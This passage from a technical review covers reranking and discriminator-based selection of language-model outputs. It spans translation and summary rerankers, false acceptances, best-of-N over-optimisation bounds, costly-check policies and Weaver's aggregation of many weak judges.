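Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced hand-designed features with a pretrained multilingual encoder of 270 million parameters. It reads the source sentence and one candidate and returns a score. Instead of labelling candidates right or wrong, the researchers rescaled the BLEU scores in each list so that the worst candidate had 0 and the best had 1, and set the target for candidate $i$ to

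$$t_i = \frac{e^{b_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/T}},$$

where $b_i$ is the rescaled BLEU score and $T$ is 0.5. Three candidates with rescaled scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 get targets of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The reranker learns to make the softmax of its own scores match these targets, so it gets some credit for preferring a good translation to a poor one even if neither is the best.

The final choice was the candidate with the highest weighted sum of the reranker's score and the generator's log probability. The comparison method, noisy-channel reranking, adds scores from a language model and from a model that translates in the reverse direction to the log probability. The table gives BLEU scores on test sentences, with 50 candidates per sentence.

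| Translation | Beam search | Noisy channel | Trained reranker | Both | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| English to German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| Russian to English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
| English to Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The trained reranker did about as well as the noisy channel with roughly half the computation. Raters who compared 750 German-to-English translations also clearly favoured the combined method over beam search, preferring it on 149 and beam search on 82. They preferred it to the noisy channel alone by 123 to 108, a difference that could easily be chance.

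This reranker did better with more candidates to choose from. On German-to-English validation data, its gain over beam search rose from 1.4 points with 5 candidates to 3.4 with 200. A version trained on 5 candidates per sentence still gained 3.2 points when choosing among 200, so the lists used in training could be much shorter.

Training data mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. The next table gives BLEU for each change made on its own, on the same validation data with 50 candidates.

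| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full reranker | 27.6 |
| Without the source sentence | 27.4 |
| Without pretraining | 26.8 |
| Only the first 3 of 12 layers | 26.7 |
| Without back-translated training data | 25.6 |
| Beam search, no reranking | 24.7 |

Back-translation makes extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary text from the target language into the source language. Without those pairs, the reranker had candidate lists for only 326,000 sentences to train on. It soon overfitted, and its gain was about two thirds smaller.

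Hiding the source sentence from the reranker lowered performance by just 0.2 points. The generator's log probability, which stayed in the sum, already measured how well the translation matched the source, so the reranker mainly had to score the translation as a piece of text.

The generator in these tests had not been trained on the back-translated pairs. When Lee and colleagues trained the generator on those pairs as well, it scored 31.6 on the validation data with beam search alone, four points more than the original generator scored with reranking. Reranking the stronger generator's candidates added 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 before. Part of the original gain therefore came from data that could have been used to train the generator.

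### Summaries: inference models that accept wrong sentences

Summarising is the closest of the four tasks to correcting factual errors. For *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers check news summaries from three systems against the articles. Two of the systems made an error in about a quarter of their summaries. In one summary of an article about a duchess expecting her second child, Prince George was due to give birth.

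The researchers tried to filter out such errors with natural language inference models, which are trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored a summary with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d} N(d, s_j),$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the model's probability that $s_j$ follows from sentence $d$ of the article. Each summary sentence thus needs support from only one sentence of the article, but the score falls if any summary sentence lacks support.

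They first ranked five candidate summaries for each of the 107 articles that had both a correct and an incorrect candidate, so a perfect choice would leave no errors.

| Choice | Incorrect summaries |
|---|---|
| Summariser's first choice | 42.1% |
| Random | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

Only BERT, the one pretrained transformer among the five models, made a large difference, correcting 25 summaries and spoiling 10. BERT wasn't available for the final test, so the researchers used ESIM to rank all 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles. Errors rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 summaries corrected and 14 spoiled. That increase could be due to chance, but ESIM's small gain on the first set had disappeared.

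These models had scored 70% to 88% on standard inference tests, so Falke and colleagues looked at individual sentences to see what went wrong. One article reported that a home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A faulty summary said that the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence at least a 96% probability of following from the article, and four of them rated it above a correct alternative. Nearly all its words appear in the article, and inference models are known to rely on such overlap. The articles also differ in style from the models' training text.

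*Falsesum* (2022) likewise attributes the poor results largely to training data that doesn't resemble the task, and instead generates inference examples from whole documents. Barrantes (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, kept the ranking method but fine-tuned transformers on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models, which made the models significantly more accurate. Both approaches replace easy training examples with ones closer to a generator's plausible mistakes. The same reasoning supports using hard negatives for factual questions.

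### Commonsense questions: ranking answers by popularity

ProtoQA is a set of questions that each have many acceptable answers, such as "What might protect you from the sun at the beach?" An answer earns more credit if more people gave it. *Masked Language Models Know Which are Popular* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2022) sampled answers from a generator and trained an encoder to rank them. The training loss resembled the one for translations, with each answer's share of the survey responses as the target.

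The table gives the score of the top answer on 102 test questions. People scored 78.4.

| Generator | No reranking | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 36.4 | 32.2 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 21.9 | 28.5 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 26.4 | 28.5 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

Reranking with DeBERTaV3 produced the same score for all three generators, although the scores of their own first choices differed by up to 14.5 points. Each generator evidently sampled enough popular answers that the result depended on the ranker. Reranking raised even GPT-2 without fine-tuning from 6.2 to 41.9. BERT, a weaker encoder, improved two generators' scores only slightly and lowered the third's.

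Luo and colleagues took wrong answers for training from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and from the questions themselves. For the beach question, these included "cold cream", "lanolin" and "beach". A ranker trained without any wrong answers did nearly as well. When the researchers used the ranker only to remove unpopular answers and left the others in order of how often GPT-2 had sampled them, the score rose only from 36.4 to 38.6. Most of the gain came from ordering plausible answers, which the ranker learned to do from the survey counts.

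On factual questions, however, a ranker trained this way would favour common misconceptions.

### Headroom, new information and realistic errors

The table compares the main results. The last column shows the gain from reranking as a share of the gain from always choosing the best candidate. ProtoQA is missing because the human score isn't a limit on what its candidate pools could reach.

| Task | Candidates | First choice | After reranking | Perfect choice | Share gained |
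|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, 2005 (F1) | 50 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 96.8 | 18% |
| Chinese to English, 2004 (BLEU) | 1,000 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 9% |
| German to English, 2021 (BLEU) | 50 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 37.4 | 39% |
| Summaries with BERT, 2019 (% incorrect) | 5 | 42.1 | 28.0 | 0 | 33% |

By the same measure, Gekhman and colleagues' probe achieved 11% of the possible improvement over greedy answers to factual questions. The scales differ too much for close comparison, but the room for improvement alone doesn't predict the gain. The Chinese-to-English system, for example, could have gained the most BLEU points but achieved the smallest share of its possible improvement.

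Rerankers did better when they used information that the generator's ranking lacked. In parsing, this was the structure of the finished tree. In translation, it was the probability of the source sentence given the translation, and later a large amount of extra text. In summarising, the inference models read the same article as the summariser, so they had no extra facts and could help only by better judging whether a summary matched the article. A probe on a generator's activations similarly has no facts that the generator lacks, so it can help only by making better use of them.

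The training examples also have to resemble the choices the reranker will face. The parsing and 2021 translation rerankers learned from the generator's own candidates. The inference models learned from sentence pairs made for another purpose, and most failed on a summariser's mistakes. ProtoQA shows that realistic wrong answers aren't always necessary, but its ranker had graded labels for the quality it was meant to rank. Factual questions rarely come with such labels, so the wrong answers have to supply most of the training signal.

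Current systems translate and summarise far better than these generators did, and a reranker usually adds less to a better generator. Lee and colleagues' gain roughly halved when their generator had more data, and fine-tuning GPT-2 cut the ranker's gain on ProtoQA from 35.7 points to 17.4. The Wikidata reranker, tested in 2026, followed the same pattern. Reranking translations or summaries from a current model will therefore probably bring smaller gains than the table shows, unless the reranker has evidence or training data that the generator lacks.

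## How selection fails and what reduces the damage

A discriminator can classify most answers correctly and still select wrong ones. Wrong candidates usually outnumber correct ones, so even a discriminator with a low error rate accepts many of them, and drawing more samples adds more wrong candidates.

### False acceptances

Suppose 5% of a generator's samples are correct, and a pass-or-fail discriminator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or 32%, are correct.

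If the program samples until an answer passes, it returns a correct answer 25% of the time with a limit of 10 samples and 32% with a limit of 40. Further samples add nothing, although 40 samples contain a correct answer 87% of the time. The formula for the odds that an accepted answer is correct shows why:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t}{f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of samples that are correct, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the discriminator accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The number of samples doesn't appear. Cutting $f$ from 10% to 1% raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 32% to 83%. Raising $t$ from 90% to 100% raises it only to 34%.

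A program that can draw many samples can therefore tolerate rejecting some correct answers. With a stricter threshold that accepts 50% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, 72% of accepted answers are correct, but it takes an average of 29 samples to get an accepted answer instead of 7. Saad-Falcon and colleagues make the same point about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They used 250 labelled examples to improve the prompts of language-model judges, which raised precision by 3.8% on average, mostly by making the judges more cautious.

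Extra samples are riskier when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose 80% of samples are correct on half of the questions and 2% on the other half. With the first discriminator, 97% of accepted answers are correct on the easy questions and 16% on the hard ones. If the program draws one sample per question, 86% of accepted answers are correct, because most of them are to easy questions. If it keeps sampling until every question has an accepted answer, only 56% are correct. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two samples per question.

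Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's own tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the accepted programs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

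Programs from weaker models more often passed the first tests but failed the second. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early. This rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. When the relative harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

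Repeated samples of the same short factual answer get the same verdict, so the risk of selecting a wrong answer depends on how many distinct wrong answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool holds one correct answer and nine distinct wrong ones, and the program picks at random among those accepted. If the verdicts are independent, it returns the correct answer 59% of the time when $f$ is 10% and 86% when $f$ is 1%. With 39 distinct wrong answers, the figures fall to 22% and 74%.

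Labelling about 100 accepted answers as right or wrong shows whether a discriminator has this problem, especially if the results are split by how many samples each question needed. The remedies are a stricter threshold and retraining on the wrong answers it accepted. If accepted answers to some kind of question are still correct only 32% of the time, the program should decline those questions unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than half the benefit of a correct one.

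### When the highest score belongs to an error

Continuous scores create a different problem, because one overrated wrong answer in the pool is enough to displace a correct one. For example, the generator might give the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and a particular wrong answer 0.002, while the discriminator scores that wrong answer highest and the correct answer second.

| Samples | Correct answer in pool | Overrated error in pool | Final accuracy |
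|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 2% | 64% |
| 40 | 99% | 8% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 14% |

This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an influential early analysis, studied how optimising against an imperfect reward model can make the true results worse. The fall in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples is an earlier example.

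In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N with 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer. The "cautious" columns are for the researchers' own method, described below.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, cautious |
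|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of answers gave worse results on GSM8K than taking one at random. The margins of error on MMLU are about five or six points, so most of the differences between the two methods on that benchmark could be due to chance.

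### How far selection can move the answers

If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $N$ samples is at most $Np$, so selection can multiply its probability by at most $N$. With 10 samples, the reranker returns the overrated error in the example at most 2% of the time, whatever its score.

Researchers often measure the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N, this is the average, over the answers it returns, of the logarithm of an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for it and shows that it is an upper bound:

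$$\text{shift} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The bound is 1.40 for 10 samples, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, so the shift grows slowly. The shift is smaller when single answers have high probabilities, as in short factual answering. If a discriminator always picked Volvo from 1,000 samples in the bus example, the shift would be $\log(1/0.012) \approx 4.4$. But a small shift can do a lot of harm, since always returning a wrong answer that the generator gave a probability of 0.40 is a shift of only 0.9.

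Huang and colleagues bound the loss in accuracy directly. When every answer is either right or wrong, their result for best-of-N becomes

$$1 - \text{accuracy} \lesssim e^{-N\pi} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of samples that are correct, $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the scores on the generator's samples, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The first term is roughly the chance that the pool holds no correct answer. The second comes from the limit above: if selection multiplies no answer's probability by more than $N$, it multiplies the average squared error by at most $N$.

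If the constant is 1, $\pi$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the bound is 0.46 for 20 samples, 0.20 for 80 and 0.40 for 400. This is a worst case, but the researchers also construct examples in which the loss grows at about this rate. The best $N$ is therefore finite, and it has to be measured because few people will know $\varepsilon$ for their own discriminator.

Their cautious method, inference-time pessimism, returns each answer $a$ with probability

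$$p(a)\,\max\left(0, \frac{D(a) - m}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $m$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score can multiply an answer's probability only by a limited factor, which doesn't grow with $N$. In the example with the overrated error, suppose that error scores 1.0, the correct answer 0.9 and everything else 0.2. With $\beta = 0.05$, the method returns the correct answer 98% of the time and the overrated error 2% of the time, however many samples the program draws. The value of $\beta$ matters, though. In the table above, the researchers used whichever value worked best, which favours their method.

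The weighted sum of $\log p$ and $\text{logit}\,D$ gives similar protection. If the discriminator scores the overrated wrong answer 0.99 and the correct answer 0.90, the wrong answer ranks higher only when $\lambda$, the weight on $\text{logit}\,D$, is above 1.63.

Over-optimisation is easy to recognise on labelled development questions, because the average score of the chosen answers keeps rising with $N$ while their accuracy falls. The simplest remedy is to cap $N$ where accuracy peaks. Adding the highest-scoring wrong answers to the discriminator's training data addresses the cause, which is that the discriminator scores some wrong answers too highly.

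### Errors that the generator and discriminator share

Some wrong answers that the discriminator scores too highly are common among the candidates. A discriminator trained on text similar to the generator's training data is likely to accept the same popular misconceptions, and drawing more samples only produces more copies of them.

Frequent associations can have the same effect even when a model knows the relevant facts. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him, perhaps because its training text links him more strongly to the label.

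To test whether frequency causes such errors, the researchers continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training text mentioned one of these facts more often for one person. The more unequal the mentions, the more that fact biased the models towards the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

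Tong and colleagues argue that different errors need different detectors. Disagreement among samples works best when a model's reasoning is unstable, and outside evidence when its knowledge is missing or wrong. To detect errors caused by misleading associations, they find the keyword that most affects the model's preference between two answers, remove it and ask again. The model often switches to the correct answer if its first was wrong, and usually becomes uncertain if its first was right. This method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer. A reranker already has the competing answers, so it could run the same test on its top two candidates.

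A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. In the opening example, suppose an answer passes only if two judges accept it, and each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of wrong answers, and 81% of the answers that pass are correct. If the second judge accepts half of the wrong answers that the first one accepts, only 46% of the answers that pass are correct.

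When the discriminator shares the generator's misconceptions, it wrongly accepts the generator's most probable wrong answers more often than its rare ones. Outside evidence can fix this if the sources don't repeat the same misconceptions. A judge from another model family may help a little, but more samples or more judges of the same kind won't fix the problem.

### A new generator or topic

An unchanged discriminator can start to fail when the generator changes. If a new generator is correct on 2% of samples instead of 5%, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 32% to 16%, even if the discriminator judges as well as before. The discriminator may also judge less accurately, because the new generator makes different errors. A change of topic has similar effects, and probes in particular often transfer poorly between tasks.

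Detector rankings nearly reversed in an audit by Mittal and Mittal, which shows how unstable comparisons between detectors can be. Two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to run on small devices, each answered 200 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors that need no training.

| Detector | What it measures | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words shared with five other samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
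| SelfCheckGPT | Samples that contradict the answer | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among the samples | 0.691 | 0.892 |

The best detector for Llama ranked third for Qwen, and the worst for Llama ranked first for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal. But with only four detectors, a correlation at least this negative would occur by chance one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orderings). The audit also scored just one answer per question, so it tested how well the detectors flag errors, not how well they choose between candidates. These results justify retesting a detector on each new model, but they are weak evidence that rankings usually reverse.

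After a change of generator, a shift in the distribution of the discriminator's scores can give an early warning, without any labels, that fewer of the accepted answers are correct. Labelling a random sample of 100 accepted answers then gives an estimate of the share that are correct, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. If that share has fallen, the threshold for accepting answers needs resetting, and the discriminator may need retraining on the new generator's errors.

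### Sending the best candidates to a costlier check

Sometimes a reliable check exists, such as a person looking up the answer to a factual question, but it is too slow or expensive to run on every candidate. The program can then use the discriminator's score only to decide which candidates to check.

Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the cheapest way to find a correct answer. Let $c_g$ be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, $c_v$ the cost of one check, and $h$ the probability that a candidate with a given score is correct. The best policy is to check a candidate whenever $h$ is above a threshold $\tau$, which satisfies

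$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}[\max(h - \tau, 0)] = \tau c_g.$$

The average cost of finding a correct answer is then $c_v/\tau$.

For example, suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 20. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of those are correct, compared with 1% of the rest. The equation becomes $20 \times 0.1 \times (0.5 - \tau) = \tau$, which gives $\tau = 1/3$, so the program should check only high-scoring candidates. To find a correct answer, it generates 20 candidates and checks two of them on average, which takes 60 units in total. Checking every candidate would take about 356.

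In practice, nobody knows $h$ for a new question, so the researchers' method, ADAP, works in rounds with increasing resources. In each round it generates more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones and checks those at the top, stopping at the first correct answer. Harder questions therefore get more rounds. The researchers prove that ADAP uses, on average, at most 154 times the resources of the best policy with full knowledge, but this bound is too loose to predict actual use.

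To solve every problem, as ADAP did, a policy with fixed numbers of candidates and checks needed at least 2.9 times ADAP's average compute on HMMT maths problems and 5.5 times on LiveCodeBench programming problems. With the same average compute as ADAP, the fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of HMMT trials and 88% of LiveCodeBench trials.

The guarantee requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. This is false when the discriminator scores some wrong answers too highly, which is probably happening if the highest-scoring candidates keep failing the check. The tests left out problems with no correct sample, where ADAP would search forever. Gekhman and colleagues found no correct answer among 1,000 samples on 56% of their factual questions, so a program used in practice needs to limit the number of checks and decline to answer when it reaches that limit.

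### Combining many weak judges

When no reliable check exists, a program can combine several unreliable ones. Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from 33 reward models and language-model judges, estimates how reliable each one is from how often they agree.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and three judges make independent errors, equally often on right and wrong answers. The first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If judge $i$ has accuracy $a_i$ and $e_i = 2a_i - 1$, then twice the agreement between two judges, minus 1, equals the product of their $e$ values. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

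$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

This gives $e_1 = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90% for the first judge, and accuracies of 80% and 70% for the others. The method needs no labeled answers, but it must assume that most judges do better than chance, because three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other just as often.

Weaver estimates how often each judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, by finding the rates that best fit the agreements between judges, and then combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. When a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones accepts an answer, it adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to that answer's log odds. A judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones adds only $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$.

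The method needs a few labels to estimate the share of correct answers and to turn each judge's scores into yes-or-no verdicts. In one test, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Setting the cut-offs with labels for 1% of the questions raised it to 84.5%, and using labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labeling more than 5% didn't help. In another test, dropping judges that accepted or rejected nearly everything raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

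The main results use 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond and the two MMLU sets are multiple-choice, so their coverage partly reflects guessing.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of 10 leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
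| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver beat a majority vote by 15.5 points and the plain average by 18.6. It also scored slightly higher than single answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which averaged 86.7%.

Most of the gain over the plain average seems to come from identifying the judges that are good at the task. That average used the ten top models in a public ranking. The researchers also picked the five reward models that were most accurate on the test questions themselves. On the three benchmarks where they report this, those five averaged 82.3%, compared with 62.7% for the ten and 85.2% for Weaver. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions could therefore get much of the benefit by testing the available judges and averaging the best. Asking one reward model five times with different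 prompts didn't help.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and judges of at most about 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%. A majority vote averaged 57.2%, and picking a correct answer whenever the generator had produced one would have averaged 97.4%. Weak judges can thus improve a weak generator's results a lot and still miss many of its correct answers. None of these benchmarks tests short factual answers, where judges that had learned the same misconceptions would violate the assumption that their errors are independent.

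### The cost of many judges and a smaller substitute

Generating 100 answers and running all the judges on them took about 35 times as much computation per question as generating the answers alone. To reduce this computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and one answer.

The researchers trained the encoder on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. It averaged 86.0% across the four benchmarks, about 98% of the full system's accuracy. The training needed no further correctness labels, but it needed many similar questions. When trained on only 5% of the questions, the encoder averaged 68.4%, the same as taking the first answer.

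The full system used 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), and the version with the encoder used 1.01, about 97% less. The paper also reports a 99.97% reduction. Both figures can be correct if the totals include generating the answers and the higher figure counts only the judging, since the encoder adds 0.57% to the compute used for generation.

Judging takes a larger share of the computation when answers are short, because the judges have to read the whole question while the generator writes only a few tokens. In the earlier example with a 100-token question, 40 samples and six distinct answers, generation takes about 300 tokens. If 33 judges the size of the generator each read the question once and score the six answers without reasoning, they process about 4,300 tokens. The encoder processes 630, but with a 9-billion-parameter generator that takes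 only as much computation as 28 of the generator's tokens. All the judges still have to score the training questions first, so the encoder saves computation overall only if it then scores many more questions of the same kind.
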